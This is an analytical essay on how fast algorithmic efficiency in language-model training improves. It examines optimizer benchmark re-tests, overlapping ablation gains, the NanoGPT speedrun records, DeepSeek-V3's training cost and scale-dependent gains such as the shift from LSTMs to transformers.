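Individual figures are less certain than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 10–30% and 70% for rotary encoding. They expect the gain to depend on how much text the model processes at once, which was only 128 tokens here. The gap between AdamW and SGD, an older and simpler optimizer, depends on how well SGD's settings are chosen. A 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap, although researchers had long thought SGD inherently worse for transformers.

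### Gains that overlap

With all of these changes, including the new architecture, the modern transformer needed 7.9x less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss at this scale. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted 21.7x.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among the newer components alone. They built a "retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The separate ablations predicted that the modern version would be 3.55x more efficient, but the measured difference was 1.33x. In both comparisons the prediction is about 2.7 times too high. The second shortfall therefore probably explains most of the first, and the two shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

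The size of the shortfall also depends on how the gains are calculated. The figures above come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give gains of 2.7x for the modern transformer over the retro one and 5.9x over the LSTM. Both are still below the predictions, but 2.7x is much closer to the predicted 3.55x than the fitted figure is.

Gundlach and colleagues use a car as an analogy. A Model T engine put in a new car might run much worse than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't suit it. Anyone who measured the value of a modern engine this way would overestimate it, and would do the same for every other part.

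Gains multiply correctly if a lab measures each one on top of everything it has already adopted. If the first improvement cuts the compute for a given loss from 100 units to 80, and the second cuts it from 80 to 64, each is a 1.25x gain, and their product equals the total gain of 100/64, or about 1.56x. A lab that measures this way can trust its total, at least for training runs of that size. Amodei doesn't say whether his 4x was measured this way.

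Published gains usually can't be multiplied together, because each paper compares its own method with a common baseline. For example, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten new optimizers whose inventors claimed to beat AdamW, eight by 2x, one by 1.4x and one by 3x. Multiplying these claims would give a gain of over 1,000x, but most of the ten replace the same component, so a developer who adopts one gives up most of the others.

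### What remained of the optimizer claims

Optimizers are the best category for checking published multipliers because several groups have repeated the comparisons under controlled conditions. AdamW, for years the standard optimizer for language models, scales each parameter's update separately. The strongest alternatives, such as Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and transform the whole update at once.

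Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They used between one and eight times the amount of data usually considered optimal for a model's size. For each optimizer they:

1. changed one setting at a time and kept the change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003;
2. repeated this until no further change helped;
3. re-tuned only the settings that mattered as the models grew, and extrapolated the best values to 1.2 billion parameters;
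4. fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data, and read off how much data AdamW would need to match the rival.

At a fixed model size, the ratio between the two amounts of data is also the compute multiplier, apart from the optimizer's own arithmetic.

No optimizer tested was more than 1.4x as efficient as AdamW. Matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3x as efficient on models of up to 520 million parameters, and the others averaged less than 1.2x. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best gain was about 1.1x and no longer improved benchmark results. With the most data, AdamW averaged 67.15% across ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98%. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though this is a long extrapolation from 16 runs.

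Another controlled study, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), tested 11 methods on models of up to 720 million parameters and ranked them differently. Two refinements of AdamW, AdEMAMix and MARS, outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while those by Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches make the adjustments noisier, which favours methods that average out the noise.

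### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

Many of the original claims used an AdamW baseline with settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that raising only the learning rate in these settings made AdamW about twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new method's measured multiplier is its true multiplier times the speedup the baseline would get from proper tuning. If tuning would make the baseline twice as fast, a well-tuned rival with no advantage appears to give a 2x gain, and one with a true gain of 1.3x appears to give 2.6x.

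Using identical settings for both methods doesn't solve this, because different optimizers need different settings. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, works best at about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so comparing them at 0.1 would put Lion at a disadvantage.

Even careful researchers can end up with a weak baseline. The Sophia paper, which claimed a 2x speedup, did tune AdamW's learning rate. But according to Wen and colleagues, its software did not fully shuffle the training data, so AdamW needed a much lower learning rate than it otherwise would have. In the re-test, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters. The SOAP paper tuned its baseline independently, and its claimed 1.4x speedup was among the closest to the re-test result.

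Low numerical precision can also inflate measured speedups. *ARO* (2026), which tested optimizers on models of up to 8 billion parameters, reports "unrealistic high speedup numbers over AdamW" in experiments that stored the main copy of the parameters in a low-precision format.

These errors matter so much because large differences in compute produce small differences in loss. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, describe the relation as L ∝ C^(−α), where L is the loss, C the training compute and α can be as low as 0.05. For small changes,

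dC/C = −(1/α) × dL/L

so a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in estimated compute. Under the same formula, Amodei's small multiplier of 1.2x lowers the loss by only 0.9%. A 2x multiplier lowers it by 3.4%, and a 10x multiplier by 11%. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a few rounds of routine tuning cut AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263, or 1.1%. This is more than a 1.2x improvement would bring, so a paper with a slightly neglected baseline can report a small gain where none exists.

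### Does the gain shrink as models grow?

Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers fades as models grow. They found a steady gain of about 1.4x for Muon, SOAP and a related method called Shampoo on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This required adjusting the learning rate and weight decay for network size by specific rules. When they left the settings unchanged, the gain vanished rapidly as the models grew. When they used a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters was below 1.1x, close to the result in the earlier benchmark. They suspect that most of the disagreement between the studies comes from imperfect settings for the largest models, which take too much compute to tune thoroughly.

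Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed up the benchmark in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* and again measured a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But they raised the gain to 20–30% by adding Hyperball, which keeps constant the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each adjustment to it. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this version of Muon and reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. They chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so this result is open to the objection they raised against others in their first paper. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes the method's behaviour to a larger effective learning rate early in training. If that is right, a better learning-rate schedule might give ordinary optimizers part of the same benefit.

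The ranking also depends on the length of training. Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, trained models of 51 to 253 million parameters on up to 256 times the usual optimal amount of data, and tuned the learning rate separately for every combination. Muon kept a roughly constant advantage over AdamW. ADANA, an optimizer that uses more and more past information as training goes on, started well behind Muon but overtook it in the longest runs, so a short test would have led researchers to discard it.

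The evidence best supports multipliers of about 1.1x to 1.4x for the best new optimizers, a saving of roughly 9% to 29% of the training data, at the sizes tested and if a developer sets them up well. Both size and setup matter in practice. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, ran Muon and AdamW with 23 candidate settings each on very small language and image models. Muon reached a lower test loss on equal data in all 20 paired comparisons. But picking a setting at random lowered Muon's average performance by 13.7% relative to its best setting, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten tries, the shortfalls fell to 0.7% and 0.1%.

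The same experiment has a different winner when the optimizers get equal time on the same chip. AdamW was then ahead on both language models, by 3% and 7% on the paper's measure of loss over the whole run, because Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of its training time. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying this result to large models, for which engineers have written much faster versions of Muon. Wen and colleagues put the overhead at under 10% with a proper implementation.

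### Mixture-of-experts and tokenizers

Two other well-known improvements are hard to test on small models, so Gundlach and colleagues rely on the literature. One is the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this reduces training compute by at most 2x. One study they cite reports a slightly smaller saving, and a comparison at equal compute suggests a much smaller one. Another reports a larger gain but did not hold compute equal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows for 3x, on the grounds that DeepSeek's version includes refinements that Gundlach and colleagues did not consider.

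The evidence on tokenizers is weaker. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into the tokens a model reads, and a good one needs fewer tokens for the same text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%, or 1.68x, but they consider it too uncertain to include in their main totals. Loss per token can't be used to compare tokenizers, because changing the tokenizer changes what a token is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the 68% figure comes from an unusually bad choice, a tokenizer built only on English text and then used for several languages. Developers have used variants of the same basic method since before the transformer, so the real gain over the period was probably much smaller.

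Gundlach and colleagues multiply their measured 7.9x gain by about 2x for mixture-of-experts, 3x for better data and 1.6x for tokenizers, which gives 75.8x at small scale. Their results on overlapping gains suggest this product is too high. Even so, it is far below the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a few improvements whose gains grow with the size of the training run.

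### Many small gains, few large ones

The public evidence fits Amodei's three sizes fairly well. Most components that researchers have tested separately save less than a third of the compute. Pre-normalisation, AdamW and mixture-of-experts come close to 2x under favourable assumptions. The few candidates for 10x change the kind of system that developers build. They include the move from LSTMs to transformers, at least in large training runs, and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times more pre-training compute, but these models need much more compute when they run.

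Published figures probably exaggerate the small gains most. A baseline that wastes half its compute can make a worthless idea look like a 2x improvement, but not a 10x one. Selective publication probably makes this worse, since a research group that tries many ideas against a noisy baseline has more reason to write up the ones that seemed to win. Whether developers adopt a method is a useful check on such claims. When Wen and colleagues published their benchmark in 2025, they noted that the new optimizers still weren't widely used, with the notable exception of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model trained with a variant of Muon.

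None of this tests Amodei's claim that companies find many multipliers, because the companies don't publish a list of them. Gundlach and colleagues could only remove components they knew about, and they acknowledge that their total may miss less widely known innovations. Their FLOP counts also exclude engineering work that Amodei includes. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the first version of FlashAttention made some training setups three times faster, and that one public speed contest gained 9% just from a newer version of the standard software library.

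Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a new discovery from a repeated one. DeepSeek published several of its efficiency methods, including a way to push mixture-of-experts further than before. Amodei expects American companies to apply them too, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". If US labs had already discovered and used one of these methods, it would still appear in the public record only once, and later than its first use.

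## How often do improvements arrive?

A yearly total depends on how large the gains are and how many arrive. A 4x year could consist of one 2x gain and four 1.2x gains (4.1x together), or of about eight 1.2x gains (4.3x). A 10x gain that comes once every three years contributes 10^(1/3), or about 2.2x a year, so developers would need only one more 2x gain each year to reach 4x. If a year brings n₁ gains of size m₁, n₂ gains of size m₂ and so on, the yearly factor R follows from

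ln R = n₁ × ln m₁ + n₂ × ln m₂ + …

When all the gains have the same size m, a year needs ln R / ln m of them:

| Size of each gain | Gains needed for 2x a year | For 4x a year | For 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03x | 23 | 47 | 78 |
| 1.1x | 7.3 | 14.5 | 24 |
| 1.2x | 3.8 | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| 2x | 1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 10x | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

If gains overlap, more of them are needed. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined changes gave only about two thirds of the predicted gain on a log scale. At that rate, a 4x improvement in a year takes 11 gains of 1.2x instead of 7.6. Their comparison of newer and older transformers puts the number between 10 and 34, depending on the calculation.

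### The NanoGPT speedrun

No AI company publishes a dated list of its improvements. The best public substitute is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A run must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) took this target from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Karpathy's code took 45 minutes to reach it. Contestants can change almost anything except the stream of training and test text, and must submit enough runs to show statistically that the average loss meets the target.

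The log in *Modded-NanoGPT* lists 41 records from 28 May 2024 to 24 October 2025. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, counts 77 records from 36 contributors by March 2026, with a total speedup of 31x.

| Period | Records | Training time | Total gain | Typical gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – January 2025 | 2–21 | 45 → 2.93 minutes | 15.3x | 1.09x |
| January – October 2025 | 22–41 | 3.01 → 2.35 minutes | 1.29x | 1.01x |
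| October 2025 – March 2026 | 42–77 | 2.35 → 1.43 minutes | 1.64x | 1.01x |

The typical gain is the median in the first two rows and the geometric average in the third. The second row starts at a higher time than the first row ends at because the organisers changed the timing rules and remeasured record 21.

The time has kept falling since. Three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026, as djdumpling (2026) recounts in *modded nanoGPT WR*. In a social media post that June, Wang (2026) reported 77.34 seconds, which would make the total speedup 35x.

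Across the first 40 steps, the median gain was 1.03x. The largest, 1.47x, came from record 5, which combined four changes to the network. Five steps account for just over half of the total gain on a log scale. The median gap between records was 4 days, but the average was 13 because two gaps lasted about four months each.

These gaps reflect who was competing as much as the supply of ideas. Jordan was the only entrant before the first long gap. In the busiest month, from early September to early October 2025, one contributor set 7 of the 12 records. Together, the 12 records cut the time by a factor of 1.19, about the size of one of Amodei's small multipliers. A single record can also combine several improvements, as record 20 did when it merged at least five changes from six people.

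Much of the early burst came from applying known techniques to an old design. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea and found only one invention, the Muon optimizer, among the first 20, while a third of the later records were inventions. Over the whole period, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7x speedup, adapted techniques 3.0x and inventions 1.6x. The total speedup of 31x over 22 months amounts to 6.5x a year, but that mostly measures how fast a few skilled people can catch up with the literature. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6x a year, measured in FLOP. METR reports that Whitfill's separate analysis of the speedrun gives a similar rate.

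### Fewer operations or faster code?

A training run takes less clock time when it needs fewer operations or when the chips perform them faster. Gundlach had two AI coding tools, Claude and Codex, estimate the training FLOP behind each record. He concluded that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, and that everything else contributed only about 1.1x.

A rough check on the early records supports this. According to Jordan, Karpathy's baseline trained on 10 billion tokens and the 3-minute version on 0.73 billion. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 13.7 and the training time by a factor of 15, so the time per token fell by a factor of only about 1.1.

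This net figure understates the contribution of better code. Three of the first 21 records changed only how the calculation ran: record 6 spread Muon's extra work across the chips, another upgraded the PyTorch software library, and a third stored intermediate results at lower precision. Together they gave a 1.3x speedup. Other changes must have made each token slower to process, and some of the engineering only won that time back. Record 6, for example, spread out overhead that Muon had added.

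Karpathy had already optimised the baseline heavily, so there was also little room to make the code faster. To estimate how much earlier engineering had saved, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000–50,000, with Karpathy's $672 replication in 2024. He attributes about 10x of the saving to cheaper hardware and 3x to fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2x for faster code and fuller use of the chips. He warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four, so this last gain could be anywhere from negligible to large.

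### How far the contest resembles frontier training

The rules exclude some of the main sources of progress, because contestants can't improve the data or change the tokenizer. An unofficial run in January 2025 used a different tokenizer and finished in 2.77 minutes, 8% faster than the official record at the time of 2.99 minutes, but it didn't qualify as a record.

Two years of tuning have also made new gains hard to find. The Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas, and the one that worked cut the time by 0.7%. djdumpling calls the existing code a "tight local optimum" along nearly every direction the group tested. The log leaves out these failures, so we can't tell from it how many attempts an improvement takes. Gains this small are also hard to measure. An earlier version of the code took about 82 seconds on the official machine and 86 seconds on a rented one with the same type of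 chip, a 5% difference that is larger than the gains in most of the recent records.

Some methods that might win elsewhere fail here because the run is so short. AdEMAMix failed, although it was one of the two optimizers that beat Muon in a controlled benchmark on larger models. djdumpling explains that it and several similar optimizers accumulate information slowly and need more than the roughly 1,500 steps in a current run. Changes that would speed up each step can also lose because they require recompiling the program, which adds seconds that would be negligible in a month-long run.

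Some of the contest's improvements also work outside it. Developers of large Chinese models have adopted Muon, and Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), says that many recent improvements to his nanochat project originated in the speedrun. In an early test, Jordan scaled up the October 2024 code to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a benchmark for $233, while Karpathy's code cost $576. That is a 2.5x saving, compared with 3.4–3.8x on the small model at the time. Jordan expects that some of the tricks won't work at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. The contest is therefore better evidence that small gains keep arriving when many people look for them than it is of how often frontier companies find them.

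### Smooth progress or jumps?

The same progress can look gradual or sudden depending on which results one sees. The speedrun has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters, where a single record in January 2025 cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. Jordan set it by scaling up the code from the small track. Anyone who followed only the larger model would have seen a 12x jump, but the improvements behind it had taken 19 records and nearly eight months on the small track. Outsiders usually see an AI company's methods only when it releases a model, so they are likely to see many small gains as one large one.

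Overall gains can also look smooth when they come from rare, large changes. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the gains in language models up to 2023 and attribute 72% of the total, on a log scale, to replacing LSTMs with transformers, and another 16% to a better balance between model size and data. They conclude that progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. They attribute the smooth appearance to the growth of training runs. If a new architecture improves efficiency more at larger scale, its measured benefit rises every year as training runs grow, even if nobody discovers anything further.

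This reading depends on extrapolating from very small models, and the reconstruction falls short of Ho and colleagues' total by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues say a long tail of improvements they did not count could explain part of the gap. The reconstruction also contains only one architectural change on the scale of the transformer, and one event in eleven years is not enough to estimate a frequency.

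The evidence that improvements arrive smoothly is no stronger. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant yearly rate in their equation, so its smooth curve isn't evidence of steady progress, and their tests for a change of pace were inconclusive.

Chance makes the two patterns hard to tell apart over a few years. Suppose 10x gains arrive at random, once every three years on average. The probability that a given year has none is e^(−1/3), or 72%, and the probability of none in five years is 19%. Someone who fits a trend to those five years would miss the largest source of progress. Small gains are much steadier. If eight gains of 1.2x arrive in an average year, a typical year brings between 5 and 11, which multiply to a total of 2.5x to 7.4x.

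Progress in older fields of computer science has been uneven. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms, each for a well-defined problem such as sorting a list. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to change what people could use them for. Training a neural network is not so exactly defined, so these shares can't be used as a forecast for AI, but they suggest that a steady rate of improvement shouldn't be assumed without evidence in each case.

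### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, looked to many people like a jump. The Chinese company reported a training cost of just under $6 million for a model that came close to leading American ones on some tasks. Amodei argued that it was on trend, and his calculation has three steps:

1. Costs for a given capability fall about 4x a year, so a model a year newer than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should cost 3–4x less.
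2. DeepSeek-V3 is worse than those models, by an amount he puts at 2x on the scaling curve.
3. The two factors multiply, so a cost about 8x lower would be "totally normal".

Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek's reported $5.58 million was 5.4x lower, a smaller drop than the expected 8x. This is why he calls DeepSeek's model on trend "at best".

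However, the 8x assumes a full year of progress, and Amodei also describes DeepSeek's model as close to American models only 7–10 months older. The shorter interval lowers the expected saving:

| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Expected saving after 7 months | After 10 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.8x | 5.0x | 6.0x |
| 4x | 4.5x | 6.3x | 8.0x |
| 10x | 7.7x | 13.6x | 20x |

All the figures include Amodei's factor of 2 for lower quality. At 4x a year, a saving of 5.4x is still within the expected range of 4.5–6.3x, so his conclusion still holds, though "probably not even that" no longer follows. If Sonnet cost $50 million, the saving was 9x and DeepSeek was 1.4–2x ahead of the trend, which would be no more than one medium-sized gain.

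The test is weak, because nobody outside Anthropic can check Sonnet's cost and the factor of 2 for the quality gap is Amodei's judgement. He thinks the real gap is larger, which would raise the expected saving further. The comparison is also in dollars, so it doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of chip prices and engineering.

The most common objection at the time was to DeepSeek's own figure of $6 million. The American bank BofA called it "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a good reason not to compare the figure with the billions that American companies spend in total, as Amodei also points out. The objection applies less to his calculation, which compares the cost of training one model with the cost of training another.

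A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a repost of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero. DeepSeek built this reasoning model from V3 by reinforcement learning, without first training it on worked examples. The commenter quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, who considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1, the better-known model released alongside it. If they were right, DeepSeek's main advance was in post-training, and comparing V3's training cost with Sonnet's would not measure it.

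## Do the gains grow with the size of the training run?

Some improvements save a far larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones, so the measured rate of software progress partly reflects spending on chips.

### Two curves with different slopes

Suppose an old method and a new one both follow the usual scaling curve, with the same irreducible loss E:

Old: L = E + a × C^(−α)

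New: L = E + b × C^(−β)

A developer trains a model the new way with compute C. The old way would need some other amount, C′, to reach the same loss:

a × C′^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

m(C) = C′/C = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is constant, so the new curve is the old one shifted left. If β is larger than α, the new curve is steeper and the multiplier grows with compute. If β is smaller, the multiplier shrinks, and an idea that helps in small runs hurts in large enough ones.

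Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to LSTMs (a = 39.7, α = 0.067) and to a modern transformer (b = 86.2, β = 0.093), both with E = 1.9. These fits give a multiplier of about 9.4 × 10^(−6) × C^0.39, which grows by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^15 | 6x |
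| 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 | 37x |
| 10^19 | 2 × 10^21 | 220x |
| 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300x |
| 10^23 | 8 × 10^26 | 7,900x |

These figures are calculated from rounded coefficients, so they differ slightly from the paper's. Only the first row is within the range of the experiments for both architectures.

Because this multiplier grows with compute, its value depends on whether C is the older method's compute or the newer method's. A transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 3,200 times more compute. But an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP is matched by a transformer trained with only 340 times less, because that transformer's training run is much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues define their function by the older method's compute, but their totals fit the formula that uses the newer method's.

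### The experiments on LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text: LSTMs that follow a strong 2017 recipe, "retro" transformers close to the original 2017 design, and modern transformers. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, to make sure that no run stopped before its compute-optimal point. For each family, the researchers tried eight learning rates at 11 model sizes in short runs, and used the trend to set the rate for the full runs. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017.

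The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The newer components tested in the earlier ablations therefore barely change the slope, whereas switching from an LSTM to a transformer makes it about a third steeper. The gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a lower loss. Extrapolating to 2017 levels of compute gives a gap of about 77x.

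Even the 29x figure seems to be extrapolated beyond the data. The largest LSTM was trained on about 820 million tokens, using roughly 10^17 FLOP, and at that budget the fitted curves imply that it is only about 14 times less efficient than the modern transformer.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated the transformer's gain differently, using the translation results in the paper that introduced it. The smaller transformer in that paper took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did better at English-to-German than an earlier system that took 7.7 × 10^19, a saving of 23x. The larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and did about as well at English-to-French as a system that took 1.2 × 10^21, a saving of 52x. These comparisons overstate the transformer's gain, because both earlier systems combined several convolutional networks, which uses a lot of compute for a little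 more accuracy. Still, a gain in the tens at 2017 compute budgets makes the extrapolated 77x believable.

### Splitting the same compute differently

The other large scale-dependent gain needed no new architecture. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model (N) and more training text (D). In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into the model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at nearly the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. They fitted the loss as

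L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Gundlach and colleagues take this formula as correct and use it to calculate what the older rule would have cost. For a budget of 10^22 FLOP it gives:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 41 billion | 40 billion | 2.23 |
| Chinchilla | 5 billion | 320 billion | 2.14 |

Under Kaplan's rule, the shortage of data accounts for more than 80% of the avoidable loss. A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule would reach a loss of 2.23 with 3.4 times less compute.

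The saving grows with scale, from about 1.0x at 10^19 FLOP to 1.2x at 10^20 and 7.3x at 10^23. For very large budgets, it grows roughly with the square root of compute. A group that trained only small models would have had little reason to question Kaplan's older rule. The calculation assumes that developers would otherwise have followed that rule exactly, so it estimates the extra compute the rule would have required, not what companies actually saved.

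### The total at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolate all of this to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier training run in 2023.

| Change | Multiplier | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360x | 100% |

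The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the total. The 2.6x is close to the product of the 1.33x the researchers measured for newer transformer components and the 2x they assume for mixture-of-experts. A gain of 3,360x from 2012 to 2023 averages 2.1x a year, while Ho and colleagues estimated 2.83x a year from published models.

The first version of the paper estimated a total gain of 6,930x over the same period, and much of the commentary still uses that version's figures. In the revision, the measured gap at a loss of 5.3 rose from 6.3x to 7.9x, but the extrapolated total fell by half. The small runs evidently constrain the total only loosely.

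### Progress relative to what?

If the multiplier depends on compute, then the rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way, each trained with more compute than the last. Their multiplier over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their multiplier over ordinary ("dense") transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2x.

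The 63% comes entirely from bigger budgets. With an exponent of 0.39, compute growth of about 3.5x a year produces it. A tenfold larger budget gives 24 times as much effective compute, measured in LSTM training. Crediting 10x of that to compute leaves 2.4x credited to software, even though nobody improved the software in the meantime.

This affects the estimates from past models, because a trend measured against an old baseline can continue for years without any improvement on the methods developers already use. Ho and colleagues can't tell from their data how much of their trend arose this way, since versions of their equation with exponents that change over time fitted almost as well as the version with fixed ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes that better software raises capability by the same amount at every level of compute. It discusses the alternative, in which better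 software makes extra compute more valuable, but leaves testing it for future work, since that would need leading models trained at very different scales.

The paper's estimates for Meta's models, yearly rates of 5x, 4x and 20x, imply that a given increase in compute improved capability less in the newest family, LLaMA 3.1, than in the two older ones. If slopes were steepening, it would have improved capability more. This is weak evidence because each family has so few models, but it fits the finding that transformers from different years have similar slopes.

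### Can runs this small support the conclusion?

The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs of up to 10^17 FLOP to a budget of 10^22. Nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check it. Small errors in the LSTM's slope therefore have large effects, which Gundlach and colleagues explore by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction:

- If the altered curve still passes through the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year.
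- If they change the exponent and leave the coefficient alone, the total ranges from 17x to 2.16 million. But these curves no longer agree with the losses that the researchers measured, so the range overstates the uncertainty.

In both cases the two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the gain.

Statistical error matters less. The stated margin on the LSTM exponent is 0.001, and changing the exponent by that much changes the total by a factor of about 1.4 if the curve stays fixed at 10^16 FLOP. A more serious concern is that the larger LSTMs may have had poor settings, which would flatten their curve. The optimizer studies had the same problem with Muon. Gundlach and colleagues found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version at every size, and they removed dropout, an older technique for preventing overfitting, because it raised the loss. But they also say they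 found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field took years to work out the best way to scale transformers.

Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects the slope. According to the paper's review, one study found that different recurrent networks improve with data at the same rate, and another, on translation, found little difference between several transformer designs and a transformer-LSTM hybrid. But a 2021 study of speech models found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs.

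The calculation also combines two incompatible curves. The transformers in the experiments have a compute exponent of 0.093, while the Chinchilla formula used for the change in split has one of about 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to different tokenizers and data. If the exponent varies that much with the tokenizer and data, the gap between architectures could too.

Epoch AI's survey, published in February 2026, accepts that scale dependence partly explains fast measured progress. But it notes that leading models improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence doesn't explain. Better data accounts for this more easily, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that their paper stops in mid-2023 and leaves out some tricks, which would perhaps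 add another 2x.

### Do other improvements depend on scale?

Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at every size. From published results, they estimate much larger gains for the compute-dependent improvements (20–50x for the transformer and 7–11x for mixture-of-experts) than for the compute-independent ones (about 1.7x each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation).

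They tested part of this on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and the multiplier compares the number of steps needed to reach the same loss with and without a technique. Two of the techniques limit the work in attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others. Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory.

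| Technique | Their label | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

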